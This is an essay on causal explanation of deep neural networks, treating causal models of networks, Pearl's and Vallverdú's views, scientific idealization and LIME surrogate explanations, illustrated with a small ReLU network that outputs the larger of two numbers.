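# Approximate and context-relative causal explanation of deep neural networks

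## What would a causal explanation of a neural network's behaviour be?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through several layers of simple arithmetic. Such networks label photographs, play Go and write text. Developers can inspect every number inside a network, but people still ask why it produced the output it did. Many philosophers and machine-learning researchers think the answer should be a causal explanation, which cites what produced the outcome or made a difference to it. They disagree about how much detail the explanation needs, whether parts of it may be false, and whether an explanation that is good for one person is good for everyone.

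Causal explanation looks easy in ordinary cases outside computing. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) uses the stock example of a window that shattered because someone threw a rock at it. Hardly anyone who asks why the window shattered wants to hear about the molecular structure of the glass or the long history of the rock. It is much less obvious what to cite as the cause of a neural network's behaviour.

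### How a network becomes a causal model

The basic component of a network is the unit, or neuron, which holds a single number called its activation. A unit takes the activations of the layer before it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results, usually adds one more constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The input layer holds the data, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The output layer holds the answer. The layers in between are hidden layers, and a deep network has several of them. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) puts the whole arrangement in one line:

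f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x; W₁, b₁); W₂, b₂) …; Wₙ, bₙ)

Each f is a layer, each W its weights and each b its biases.

Developers set the weights of a large network through training rather than by hand. In supervised learning, the kind of training that Räz describes, they start from a dataset of inputs with correct outputs, such as photographs of animals with the right labels. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, and an optimisation procedure, usually some version of stochastic gradient descent, changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. The developers then test the network on examples they held back. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the same input always produces the same activations.

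A trained network is easy to write as a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules that set each variable's value from the values of others. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, proved that every feedforward network (one whose signals run only from lower layers to higher ones) has a corresponding causal model. The variables are the units, and the arrows run from each layer to the next. Each unit's rule is to take the weighted sum of its inputs and apply the non-linear function. A recurrent network, which feeds its own earlier states back in, can also be written this way once it is unrolled in time, with a fresh copy of the units for every step.

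In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) draw an arrow from Y to X in a causal model if Y is a direct cause of X, meaning that a change in Y changes X for some fixed setting of all the other variables.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) states explicitly that this claim is about the computation, not about the world that the data came from. For example, a network that predicts pneumonia from X-rays might respond to a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image. The stamp would then be a cause of the prediction but not of pneumonia.

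*Machine Learning models as Mathematics* rejects even the claim about the computation. It argues that machine-learning systems are noncausal, mathematical objects, and that explanations of them resemble explanations in mathematics. This view has some merit, since nothing causes half of 14 to be 7. But a network running on a chip is also a physical process, and overwriting one stored number will change the numbers the chip computes later. Even the noncausal view relies on concrete implementations to explain why explanations of these systems run in only one direction, and it keeps much of the same theoretical apparatus. The causal reading is therefore safe enough for most purposes.

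### A network that outputs the larger of two numbers

Geiger and colleagues give an example of a network small enough to work through on paper. It takes two positive numbers, x1 and x2, and has three hidden units and one output. The hidden units use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is what happens when the input is (7, 3).

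| Variable | Rule | Value for (7, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Y1 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | ReLU(4) = 4 |
| Y2 | ReLU(x2 − x1) | ReLU(−4) = 0 |
| Y3 | ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(10) = 10 |
| Z | ½ (Y1 + Y2 + Y3) | ½ × 14 = 7 |

For positive inputs, the output is always the larger input. One of Y1 and Y2 is zero, and the other is the difference between the inputs. Y3 is the sum of the inputs. The sum plus the difference is twice the larger input, and the output is half of that. This can fail when the inputs aren't positive. For the inputs (−5, −3), the sum is −8, so Y3 is zero and the network outputs 1 instead of −3.

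This network is a causal model in the full sense, even though it has only one hidden layer and nine weights, where a large network has billions. If we hold x2 at 3 and raise x1 from 7 to 8, Y1 goes from 4 to 5, so x1 is a direct cause of Y1.

It is also not the only causal model of this network. Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed that one can always remove the hidden units by substituting their rules into the rule for the output. Here that leaves two inputs, one output and the rule "Z is the larger of x1 and x2". Both models give the right output when someone changes the inputs, but only the longer one includes the hidden units. So even when a network has a causal model, we still have to choose which one to explain it with.

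### Knowing everything and explaining little

The table above contains every low-level causal fact about why the output was 7. Geiger and colleagues point out that something like it exists for any network, since weights, activation functions and vectors of numbers account for all of its behaviour. But they say people cannot see the general principles in such an account, and so cannot use it to decide what to do. Their remedy is causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple causal model matches a detailed one under corresponding interventions.

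A post by the same group for the Stanford AI Lab calls the situation "something of a paradox" and lists what people want to know, including whether the network is robust to certain kinds of input, whether it treats all groups fairly, and whether it is safe to deploy. Nobody can look up these answers in the network's weights.

The puzzle came to machine learning partly from neuroscience. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers an artificial network for which researchers have all the connections, the dynamics of every neuron, the learning rule and the complete training history, and discusses what else they would need in order to understand it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Training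 then sets the network's millions of weights. Although Lillicrap and Kording had a complete description of the trained network, they could not say how it told a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording argued that whether people can understand a system depends on how far it can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Go has no such short list, because the rules left out would still matter a great deal. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not interpret the compressed versions. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that this reflects the world the networks learn about, since most of what a network stores about balloons or cats is particular fact that no short rule will generate. They accepted that someone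 might still find a compact description.

Researchers have learned a good deal about the insides of neural networks since 2019, but they haven't agreed on how to interpret it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a growing number of intriguing results with little consensus on a framework, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) still treats what it means to "explain" a network as an open question. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that people explain one another by beliefs and intentions without knowing any neural detail. No equally useful vocabulary exists for networks.

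Size is only part of the problem. Räz considers the reply that cites the entire history of an output, including the whole model, all the training data and the origins of both. He denies that this is an explanation, because nobody could take it in, and adds that not all of those facts are relevant to the question anyway. In the small network, relevance is the only problem left. Suppose someone asks why the output was 7 and not 3. The answer "The hidden units held 4, 0 and 10, and the output is half their sum" is true, complete and short, but the listener still has to work out what the network is doing. The answer "Because 7 is the larger number, and the network outputs the larger number" makes this clear immediately, but it leaves out the hidden units. Whether that omission is a fault in the explanation or the reason it succeeds is one of the central questions in the dispute.

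### One output, a pattern, or a history of training

"Why does it do that?" can mean several things. Someone may want to know why this network gave 7 for (7, 3), which is a question about one output. They may want to know why it gives the larger number for every pair of positive inputs, which is a question about a pattern of behaviour. Or they may want to know how the network came to have these weights. The answer to that last question is simple in this example, because Geiger and colleagues specified the weights directly, but for trained networks the question is a research field of its own.

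An explanation of a network's overall input-output pattern also covers its individual outputs. Räz notes that the relation is deductive, since anyone who knows what the network does on all inputs can derive what it does on each. This is little help with a large network, because the full input-output function is usually too complicated to grasp and people have to settle for approximations or particular cases.

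Explaining training is a separate task. Räz considers it an open theoretical problem why gradient descent finds good weights when it could get stuck at bad ones. Lillicrap and Kording nonetheless thought training was more promising to study, since the learning rules can be written down in a few pages, whereas the trained network can't. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) finds that research on the insides of trained networks has mostly described which mechanisms are there, leaving plenty to study about how and why they form.

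The philosophical accounts of causal explanation discussed here take the trained weights as given and deal with single outputs and patterns of behaviour. Räz calls this post-optimization explanation and includes the usual methods of explainable AI in it. The distinction between this and explaining how a model was trained is not always sharp. Someone refused a loan by a model may care only about that decision, but the best explanation could still include facts about how the developers trained the model.

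### Intervention, counterfactual, mechanism

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the rules for the other variables in place. Geiger and colleagues describe this as replacing the variable's own rule with a constant. With the input (7, 3), forcing Y1 to 0 leaves Y2 at 0 and Y3 at 10, and the output drops from 7 to 5. Changing the input to (3, 3) is also an intervention, on the input variables. It brings Y1 to 0 and the output to 3, but it also lowers Y3 to 6, so only the intervention on Y1 isolates Y1's contribution.

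Knowing only that an intervention has an effect explains little. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) remarks that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the already known wiring diagram. An informative experiment has to show how large the effect is and on which inputs it occurs.

A counterfactual states what would have happened had something been different. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds the condition that everything else external stays as it actually was. For example, the network received (7, 3) and gave 7, but if x1 had been 2 and x2 still 3, it would have given 3. Such claims are hard to check for an economy or a brain, but we can check them for a network by running it again with the change. As *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains, the network has no internal randomness,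 so the input and the intervention together determine every value that follows.

A mechanism consists of parts and activities organised to produce a behaviour. In the example, Y1 and Y2 together compute the gap between x1 and x2, Y3 computes their sum, and Z combines the two results. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, a network with only two hidden units, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2), can add their values to give the larger of any two positive numbers without ever computing x1 + x2.

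*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks more of a mechanistic explanation than a list of parts. The description of internal variables and causal pathways must be localized and compositional, must predict what happens on new examples, and must be open to test by intervention, always for a stated behaviour and a stated range of examples. This is one proposal among several, and the field has no shared formal definition. (Causal modellers, Geiger and colleagues included, also use "mechanism" in a narrower sense, for the rule that governs a single variable.)

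### Three answers

On the approximate and context-relative view, a causal explanation may omit or misstate some detail, and whether it is good enough depends on the inputs considered, the question asked and the people asking it. Two of the view's terms come from Vallverdú's *Approximate and Situated Causality in Deep Learning* (2020). Mechanistic accounts, such as the one Rabiza outlines, explain a network through its functional organisation, meaning what its parts do and how they work together. Counterfactual and interventionist accounts explain an output by what would have changed it. This fits the idea that causes are means of manipulating their effects, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys in *Causation and Manipulability*.

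## What is meant by approximate and situated causality in deep learning?

In his 2020 paper, Vallverdú, a philosopher at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, argues that deep learning can contribute causal knowledge, but that this knowledge is approximate and situated. He doesn't define either word formally. Roughly, causal claims are approximate because they simplify, and situated because they depend on the perspective and purposes of the community making them. He writes mostly about whether people can use deep learning to find causes in the world, such as the causes of lung cancer, and much less about what causes a network's own outputs.

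He was replying to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had argued that systems can't reason about causes if they learn from data without a causal model.

### Pearl's criticism

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels. The lowest level is association, or what we can infer about one thing from observing another. For example, customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we saw x. The middle level is intervention, such as what will happen if a shop doubles a price. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if we set X to x ourselves. The highest level is counterfactuals, such as what Joe would earn if he had finished college, given his actual salary and his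 two years of college. Pearl writes these as P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was y′.

Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. The shop can't predict from sales records alone what doubling the price will do, because customers may not behave as they did when prices rose before. Experiments are also limited, because nobody can give a patient a drug and then rerun the same case without it.

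Pearl put deep learning on the level of association, with textbook curve fitting. Some people objected that deep learning tries to avoid fitting its training data too closely. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) repeats his answer that this makes no difference, because a system that only optimises some property of the observed data stays at the level of association, whichever property that is.

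Neural networks are still useful in Pearl's scheme. Researchers state their causal assumptions as a graph, derive from it a formula for the quantity they want, and then estimate that quantity from data. Pearl says deep learning excels at the estimation.

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that Pearl's limit applies to neural networks of any size. For any structural causal model (a causal model with a probability distribution over its outside influences), some model made of neural networks matches it at all three levels. But training on observations almost never singles out that model, because other networks fit the same observations and predict different effects of interventions. "Almost never" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, like a single point on a line.

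In a made-up example, half of a population smokes, and 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer. One network might represent smoking as the cause of the extra cancers. Another might represent smoking as harmless and include an inherited trait that causes both smoking and cancer. Both fit the records perfectly. But if everyone stopped smoking, the overall cancer rate would fall from 5.5% to 1% according to the first network and stay at 5.5% according to the second. More records of the same kind won't show which is right.

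Xia and colleagues also present an algorithm that can use a causal diagram supplied by researchers to check whether the data are enough to determine a given effect, and estimate the effect if they are.

### The argument for approximate and situated causality

Vallverdú doesn't number his premises, but his argument goes roughly like this:

1. People choose the goals and data for a deep-learning system, decide how to measure its success, and judge the results.
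2. Nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation, because every test relies on background assumptions. (Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis.)
3. Any usable model of something complex simplifies it.
4. People assess counterfactuals within an accepted paradigm, meaning a shared set of rules and assumptions.
5. So the causal claims that people make with deep learning are approximate, because of premise 3, and situated, because of premises 1, 2 and 4.

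To support the point about simplifying, Vallverdú quotes Borges's story of an empire whose cartographers made a map as big as the empire, matching it point for point. Later generations found the map useless and left it to the weather. He also says that counterfactuals can block thinking when people tie them to a closed paradigm, and are otherwise just fiction.

The premises are mostly true, but how much follows from them depends on how we read the conclusion. People design bathroom scales and decide whom to weigh, but nobody's weight depends on the designer. A map that leaves out footpaths and a map that shows a nonexistent bridge are both inexact, but only the second will mislead a driver. Some deliberate falsehoods in models, known as idealizations, do help people understand, but then we need a way to tell the helpful ones from ordinary mistakes.

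Pearl could accept a version of the premise about counterfactuals, since his own answers depend on the assumptions in the graph, and he gives an example in which no data could confirm or refute those assumptions. But Pearl wants researchers to write their assumptions down so that others can see and dispute them, whereas Vallverdú's paradigms are much vaguer.

I think a modest version of the conclusion still holds, namely that the causal questions people ask, the amount of detail they want and the evidence they accept all depend on their situation.

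 It doesn't follow that the truth of the answers does.

### Does this answer Pearl?

In the 2019 preprint of the paper, Vallverdú asked whether Pearl's charge was true and replied "not at all". The published version leaves this out.

The main reply to Pearl is that people guide deep learning at every stage, so it is "context-driven" rather than data-driven. But Pearl concluded that human-level AI needs data and models to work together. If people supply the causal knowledge, the network hasn't extracted it from the data, and Pearl's point stands. The reply does work in one kind of case, when people choose to train a network on data from a randomised experiment, because such data contain information about interventions. But that information comes from the experiment, not from the fact that people chose the data, since people also choose which hospital records to use.

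Vallverdú also claims, in a section heading, that deep learning already uses counterfactual approaches, but the section doesn't describe a network that does. It mostly argues that counterfactuals are less valuable than Pearl thinks, partly because the same facts can fit several theories without settling whether a counterfactual is true. That is a real difficulty, but it is worse for a system that has only observations. The work he cites on making counterfactuals algorithmic is by Pearl, and it presents a computational model of how people evaluate counterfactual sentences, not a deep network.

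He gives better examples elsewhere in the paper. One method builds a causal model of an image-recognition network. Another, which he calls the most promising approach of its time, combines symbolic computation with counterfactuals and perturbation analysis (changing parts of a system to see what happens). Both add causal tools to ordinary learning, more or less as Pearl recommended.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem about the three levels to simplified, higher-level models. Such a model can match a detailed one on every observation and still be wrong about the effects of interventions.

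Large language models have since changed the debate. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* quotes an interview, published as Amstat News' *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), in which Pearl said that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". Text can include reports of experiments and discussions of what would have happened otherwise. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, go further, saying that models such as GPT-4 have falsified Pearl's criticism of AI, although they think structural causal models are still valuable. The theorem is unaffected, because it concerns learning from observations alone. Still, the argument from text is a stronger reply than Vallverdú's in 2020, and it fits his view that people provide the context, since people wrote the text.

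### Smoking and lung cancer

Vallverdú's main example comes from epidemiology, where researchers have long been wary of the word "cause". A standard definition of the field refers to the "determinants" of disease instead. In 1965 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill wrote that he had neither the wish nor the skill to discuss what causation means. For preventive medicine, he said, the decisive question was whether changing some feature of the environment would change how often the disease occurs. He then listed nine considerations for judging an association, now called Hill's criteria. They include how strong the association is and whether the supposed cause came first.

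Epidemiologists also found that many diseases have several causes, and began to speak of a "web of causation". Vallverdú concludes that the meaning of "cause" is somewhat fuzzy even within this one field, and that researchers can study causes with a broad range of conceptual tools. (Pearl's causal graphs have become one of them.)

Hill gives the thesis some good support. He thought that knowing a few links of a causal chain may be enough to act on, depending on the circumstances. For example, a health official can tell people to stop smoking without knowing which chemicals in smoke damage which cells. The official's explanation is true but incomplete, and whether it is good enough depends on what the official needs to do. Pearl would put Hill's decisive question, about what happens if we change something, on the level of intervention.

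The other half of the case is about R. A. Fisher, one of the most important statisticians of the 20th century. In 1950, Richard Doll and Hill published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. In 1958, Fisher dismissed the link as a false correlation. He even said one could infer from the same data that smoking helps prevent the disease, because lung-cancer patients were less likely to inhale than other people.

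Vallverdú calls Fisher's arguments silly, and writes that Fisher had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer but didn't want to accept it. He adds that this verdict doesn't rely on data collected after Fisher's death. So he judges Fisher wrong by the standards of evidence available then. He doesn't say that smoking caused cancer for Hill's community and not for Fisher's, as we might if causality were situated in a strong sense.

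The Fisher case shows that which causal claims people accept depends on their interests and commitments. It also counts against the view that causes themselves depend on these, because smoking harmed the smokers who trusted Fisher just as it harmed other smokers.

### Causes found with a network and causes inside it

Vallverdú thinks deep learning can help with disputes like this one. For example, networks can estimate people's environmental exposures from images, together with mobile phone and social media data. Suppose researchers study asthma using a network's estimates of air pollution from street photographs. They are using the network to investigate a question about the world, whether pollution causes asthma, which is different from a question about the network itself, such as whether the lorries in a photograph caused it to give a high estimate.

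A correct answer to one can be a wrong answer to the other, as with the hospital stamp on the X-rays. *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* makes the related point that causal equations extracted from predictive models will often leave out confounders, which are common causes of the things under study, and can get the causal graph wrong altogether. These equations are a starting point for explaining the world, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that they explain it well.

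Applying Vallverdú's thesis to a network's own behaviour is therefore a further step, and the paper only partly prepares for it. In section 2.3, the most relevant passage, Vallverdú says that the results of deep learning must be explainable, or else we would have a new form of magical thinking, and he presents explainable AI as an attempt to fit new tools to human cognitive limits. This gives a reason to want simplified explanations of networks and suggests that whether an explanation is good depends partly on its audience. But it doesn't show that any particular simplified explanation is correct.

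His worry that nobody can check the internal mechanisms by which networks arrive at their statistical connections also gives this reading some support. So does the image-network method mentioned earlier, which ranks the network's filters (small pattern detectors) by their counterfactual importance and is the closest the paper comes to the causes of a network's behaviour. But the worry also counts against this reading, because if nobody could check the mechanisms, nobody could tell how approximate an explanation of them was.

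The argument needs some changes to fit deep learning. Epidemiologists simplify partly because they lack information. With a trained network, all the information is available, so the case for simplifying has to rest on what people can understand and use. The human choices also differ, since people choose which inputs to consider, which internal variables to describe, which alternative outcome to compare with, and how much error to tolerate.

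The premise about counterfactuals becomes much weaker. In the small network that outputs the larger of two numbers, anyone who forces Y1 to 0 on the input (7, 3) will get 5, whatever paradigm they accept, though they may disagree about whether this was useful to try. Pearl's criticism also has less force here, since researchers can intervene on the network as well as observe it.

### No measure of error and no rule for contexts

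The published paper lists what is still missing. Researchers need to define "the level of required causal connectivity", which seems to mean how closely sets of data must be connected to count as causally connected. They also need a method for judging the weight and length of multiple causes, which presumably covers how much each cause contributes and how far back the chain goes. Vallverdú wants algorithms to consider the economy of causes (using no more than necessary), confidence in the truth of a claim, the risks of the knowledge produced, and how well that knowledge fits with the rest of science. He also wants people to check the process at particular points, or only at the end if they want more extreme and possibly mistaken results.

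The paper's main weakness is that it has no measure of approximation and no rule for which contexts count, both of which are sensible things to ask for. Without them, someone can defend any false claim by calling it approximate, or any claim at all by finding a community that accepts it.

A measure of approximation would state the range of inputs a claim covers and the size of its error, so that people could check whether the claim is approximately true. In the small network, for example, the claim that the output is x1 is exactly right for all positive inputs where x1 is at least as large as x2, such as (7, 3). For (3, 7), the claim gives 3 but the output is 7, an error of 4.

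We also need a rule for weighing causes. On the input (7, 3), setting Y3 to zero lowers the output by 5, while setting Y1 to zero lowers it by only 2, so Y3 looks more important. But suppose we ask why the output was 7 rather than the 3 that the network gives for (3, 3). Between those inputs, Y1 falls from 4 to 0 and Y3 falls from 10 to 6, and each change accounts for 2 of the 4-point difference, so the two are equally important in this comparison. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. An account of situated causality should include a rule for deciding which comparison a given question calls for, and Vallverdú's account has no such rule.

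Vallverdú (2024) returns to the subject in the book *Causality for Artificial Intelligence*. It has sections called "Operatively Defining Causality" and "Shaded Causality?", but nothing in the preface or abstract indicates that it provides a measure of approximation or a rule for choosing contexts. Its stated aim is to teach machines to identify causal patterns in data, using what we know about how living things do it.

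Vallverdú's position on counterfactuals seems to have moved towards Pearl's. In 2020 he wrote that they "just add some value (or not)". The abstract of his book describes counterfactual thinking as a necessary part of making machines intelligent, alongside statistics. In the acknowledgments he thanks Pearl for early suggestions, "even with his criticisms against my position", but doesn't describe the criticisms there.

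The thesis itself seems to have received little published discussion, but some related work shares its interest in context. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal Models* (2021) considers causal models of automated decision-making together with the social setting in which people use it. *A pluralistic (mosaic) approach to causality in health complexity*, by Russo, Broadbent and colleagues, defends a pluralism about causes in health research similar to the one Vallverdú cites from epidemiology.

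## When is an inexact explanation better than an exact one?

Scientists often explain things with models they know are false. Physicists treat gases as if their molecules never interacted, and biologists treat populations as if they were infinite. Philosophers of science have tried to work out when this is acceptable. Vallverdú's account of approximate causality lacks a standard of this kind. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, applies the philosophers' work to AI and argues that a simple model can help people understand a neural network even if it works quite differently from the network and sometimes gives a different answer. Critics think such a model offers only a plausible story.

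### Ways of being inexact

Elgin (2022) points out in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that people use "approximation" for several kinds of inaccuracy, and that we need to explain what makes a particular kind good. The table gives examples of inaccuracy, including some kinds that aren't on her list, from the small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers.

| How the claim is inexact | Claim about the network | Size of the error |
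|---|---|---|
| It leaves out a minor cause | "The output is half of Y1 + Y3" | For (3, 3.1), the missing Y2 is only 0.1, and the claim gives 3.05 instead of 3.1 |
| It misstates a relation, within a known error | "The output is the average of the inputs" | Half the gap between the inputs, so at most 0.5 if they are no more than 1 apart |
| It holds for only some inputs | "The output is x1" | None if x1 is at least as large as x2 |
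| It holds only for the average case | "The output is about 6.67" | Almost none for the mean output if both inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, but up to 6.67 for a single output |
| It is a guess from a few tests | "The output is always x1", after trying only (7, 3), (9, 2) and (6, 5) | Unknown to the person guessing |

Elgin gives examples from science for some of these. Snell's law, which describes how light bends, is accurate only for materials that have the same properties in every direction, which most don't. Economists assume that buyers are perfectly rational. No buyer is, but departures from rationality can cancel out across a market.

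A guess based on a few tests differs from other inexact explanations because its problem is a lack of evidence, and it may turn out to be exactly right. A simple model fitted to a few hundred runs of a network can be both inaccurate and poorly tested, so it may be false in ways that nobody has checked.

The claim "the output is x1" shows how much depends on the range of inputs. Suppose each input is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Half the time x1 is the larger, and the claim has no error. The rest of the time the error is the gap between the inputs, which averages 10/3. The mean error is therefore 5/3, and the worst error is 10, for the input (0, 10). But if x1 always lies between 5 and 10 and x2 between 0 and 5, the claim is never wrong. (Mean error and worst error are only the simplest of the available measures.)

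### Why scientists keep false models

The usual example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law assumes that the molecules take up almost no space and don't attract each other. No real gas is like that, and the law becomes inaccurate at high pressures. Physicists have a more accurate alternative, the van der Waals equation, but they still use the ideal gas law, and students who learn it seem to gain some real understanding of gases.

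Idealizations like these misrepresent some details as well as omitting others. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) uses the example of the London Underground map, which leaves out a lot of detail and also draws winding tunnels as neat lines.

Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, calls helpful inaccuracies "felicitous falsehoods". One of her examples is water dripping from a tap. Near the point where a drop breaks off, physicists can treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. The simplified model shows why different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. Elgin argues that a full calculation for each liquid and each tap, even if somebody could do it, wouldn't let us see that gravity was irrelevant or that all these cases shared a pattern. So she thinks idealizations are useful even to people who can handle the details.

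The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks such falsehoods do no harm because good idealizations distort only the factors that make no difference to what we are explaining. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes him as calling these factors "explanatory irrelevancies".

In the small network, for example, raising x2 from 3 to 4 while x1 stays at 7 lowers Y1 from 4 to 3 and raises Y3 from 10 to 11. These changes cancel out, and the output is still 7. So x2 has effects inside the network, but an explanation of the output can ignore them, at least until x2 passes 7.

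Physicists can check that the ideal gas law meets Strevens's standard. As Sullivan explains, they can derive a more accurate equation by adding terms for the interactions between molecules. At low pressure and high temperature, the extra terms shrink almost to zero, which confirms that the interactions hardly matter there.

Details that can be left out when answering one question may matter a lot for another. *Idealisations in Economics*, a blog post that credits Strevens with the point, gives the example of a gas spreading from an open container. Collisions between molecules greatly affect how fast the gas spreads, so a model of the spreading should include them.

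Unlike Strevens, Potochnik thinks in *Idealization and Many Aims* that scientists can also falsify things that do make a difference, if these are incidental to the pattern they want to understand. For example, biologists who study natural selection often assume an infinite population, because this removes genetic drift, meaning chance changes in how common a gene is. They can do this even when drift influenced the actual outcome, provided it didn't swamp selection. Potochnik's test is whether a false assumption departs from the truth insignificantly, given its role in the model and the model's purpose. The infinite population fails this test if the purpose is to explain what drift did.

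Potochnik's *Abandoning Veritism* describes several positions of philosophers who still insist on truth, including the view that idealizations only help people reach an explanation, which must itself be true or approximately true. She replies that falsehoods themselves help explain. Game theory can explain cooperation among both bacteria and governments, but only by falsely assuming that strategies spread exactly in proportion to their success. If we replaced this assumption with the genetic details of one species, the explanation would be more accurate but would no longer show the broad pattern. Both sides agree that explanations have to meet some standard of accuracy.

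For neural networks, I doubt it matters much whether we call an approximation a useful falsehood or a limited truth, once we have stated its limits. "The output is x1" is false as a general claim, but "the output is x1 whenever x1 is at least as large as x2" is true and explains the same cases.

Sullivan's example of a harmful idealization is a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This simplified what people wanted to know about, and the results overstated the share of pollution from farms. The assumption was later dropped.

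### How LIME builds a simple model

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one. *Fairwashing* (2019) distinguishes a global surrogate, such as a decision tree that imitates a whole network, from a local surrogate, such as a linear model that is accurate only near one input. The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016.

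Suppose a bank's network refuses someone a loan. Following Fleisher's description, LIME would explain the refusal like this:

1. Make many altered copies of the application, with a different credit score, debt or salary.
2. Run the network on each copy and record its decision.
3. Give each copy a weight, with more weight for copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results.
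5. Report which features have the most influence in the linear model, for instance as a bar chart.

With two inputs and a numerical output, the usual way to do the fourth step is to choose the numbers a, b₁ and b₂ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ wᵢ (f(zᵢ) − a − b₁zᵢ₁ − b₂zᵢ₂)²

Here zᵢ is an altered copy with the two values zᵢ₁ and zᵢ₂, f(zᵢ) is the network's output for that copy, and wᵢ is the copy's weight. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ are the explanation.

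For a photograph, the altered copies have some areas covered in grey. Fleisher describes a classifier that was good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME showed that it relied on snow in the background, because the wolves in its training photographs happened to appear with snow. This is useful to know before using the classifier on other photographs, and the linear model didn't have to resemble the network's internal workings to reveal it.

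*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) notes that LIME requires the developer to supply a set of meaningful features and a type of simple model. It adds that LIME gives no formal guarantees about its explanations, although studies found that the explanations helped users judge which of several classifiers would generalise best.

The developer's choice of weights can change the explanation completely. Take the small network and the input (7, 3). Suppose we give equal weight to all copies in which neither number changes by more than 2, and no weight to any others. Then x1 is at least 5 and x2 is at most 5 in every copy that counts, so the best linear model is "output = x1", with no error. If we instead give equal weight to all inputs between 0 and 10, the best linear model is:

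output = ½x1 + ½x2 + 5/3

This second model is more accurate over the whole range, with a mean error of about 1 and a worst error of 10/3, compared with 5/3 and 10 for "output = x1". But it is a worse explanation of why the network gave 7 for (7, 3). It implies that x2 mattered as much as x1, and that lowering x2 from 3 to 1 would have lowered the output by 1, when the output would have stayed at 7. So a smaller average error doesn't guarantee a better explanation. People who see only the coefficients also can't tell how wide a neighbourhood the developer chose.

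Even a well-chosen linear model leaves out the hidden units, the effects of large changes to the input, and the way one input's effect depends on the other, which is essential to a network that outputs the larger of two numbers. Fleisher defends leaving out large changes by arguing that people are more likely to make small ones. A loan applicant may find it more useful to hear that a slightly higher income would help than to hear about an enormous change to their existing loans.

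### Explanation or rationalization?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, objected in 2019 that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong" (quoted in Sullivan). She argued that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. She said that in many cases an interpretable model, such as a decision tree, is about as accurate, and people can see directly how it works. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that explanations produced after the fact are "fool's gold" (quoted in Fleisher), because they give people a false impression of understanding. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) calls it ironic that the usual response to a complex model is to add another layer of complex methods.

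Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and sets out what he thinks is its best version:

1. A surrogate doesn't compute the same function as the original model.
2. It doesn't match the original model's behaviour perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So surrogates don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

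He accepts the first two premises. If a simple model matched a network perfectly, he says, nobody would need the network. But he rejects the third premise, because the ideal gas law has both faults and still helps people understand gases. (*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) had already applied Elgin's felicitous falsehoods to opaque models.)

Rudin's claim that an explanation "must be wrong" is too strong for a local surrogate, which can match a network perfectly near one input without being able to replace it elsewhere. For example, "output = x1" does this near (7, 3). Her argument works better against global surrogates.

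Fleisher's harder task is to show that LIME's falsehoods resemble those in the ideal gas law rather than those in the Dutch nitrogen model. He gives three benefits they share with good idealizations. They make the model simple enough to understand, they flag factors that don't matter by giving them zero influence, and they focus attention on the causal patterns people care about by setting aside other factors that do matter.

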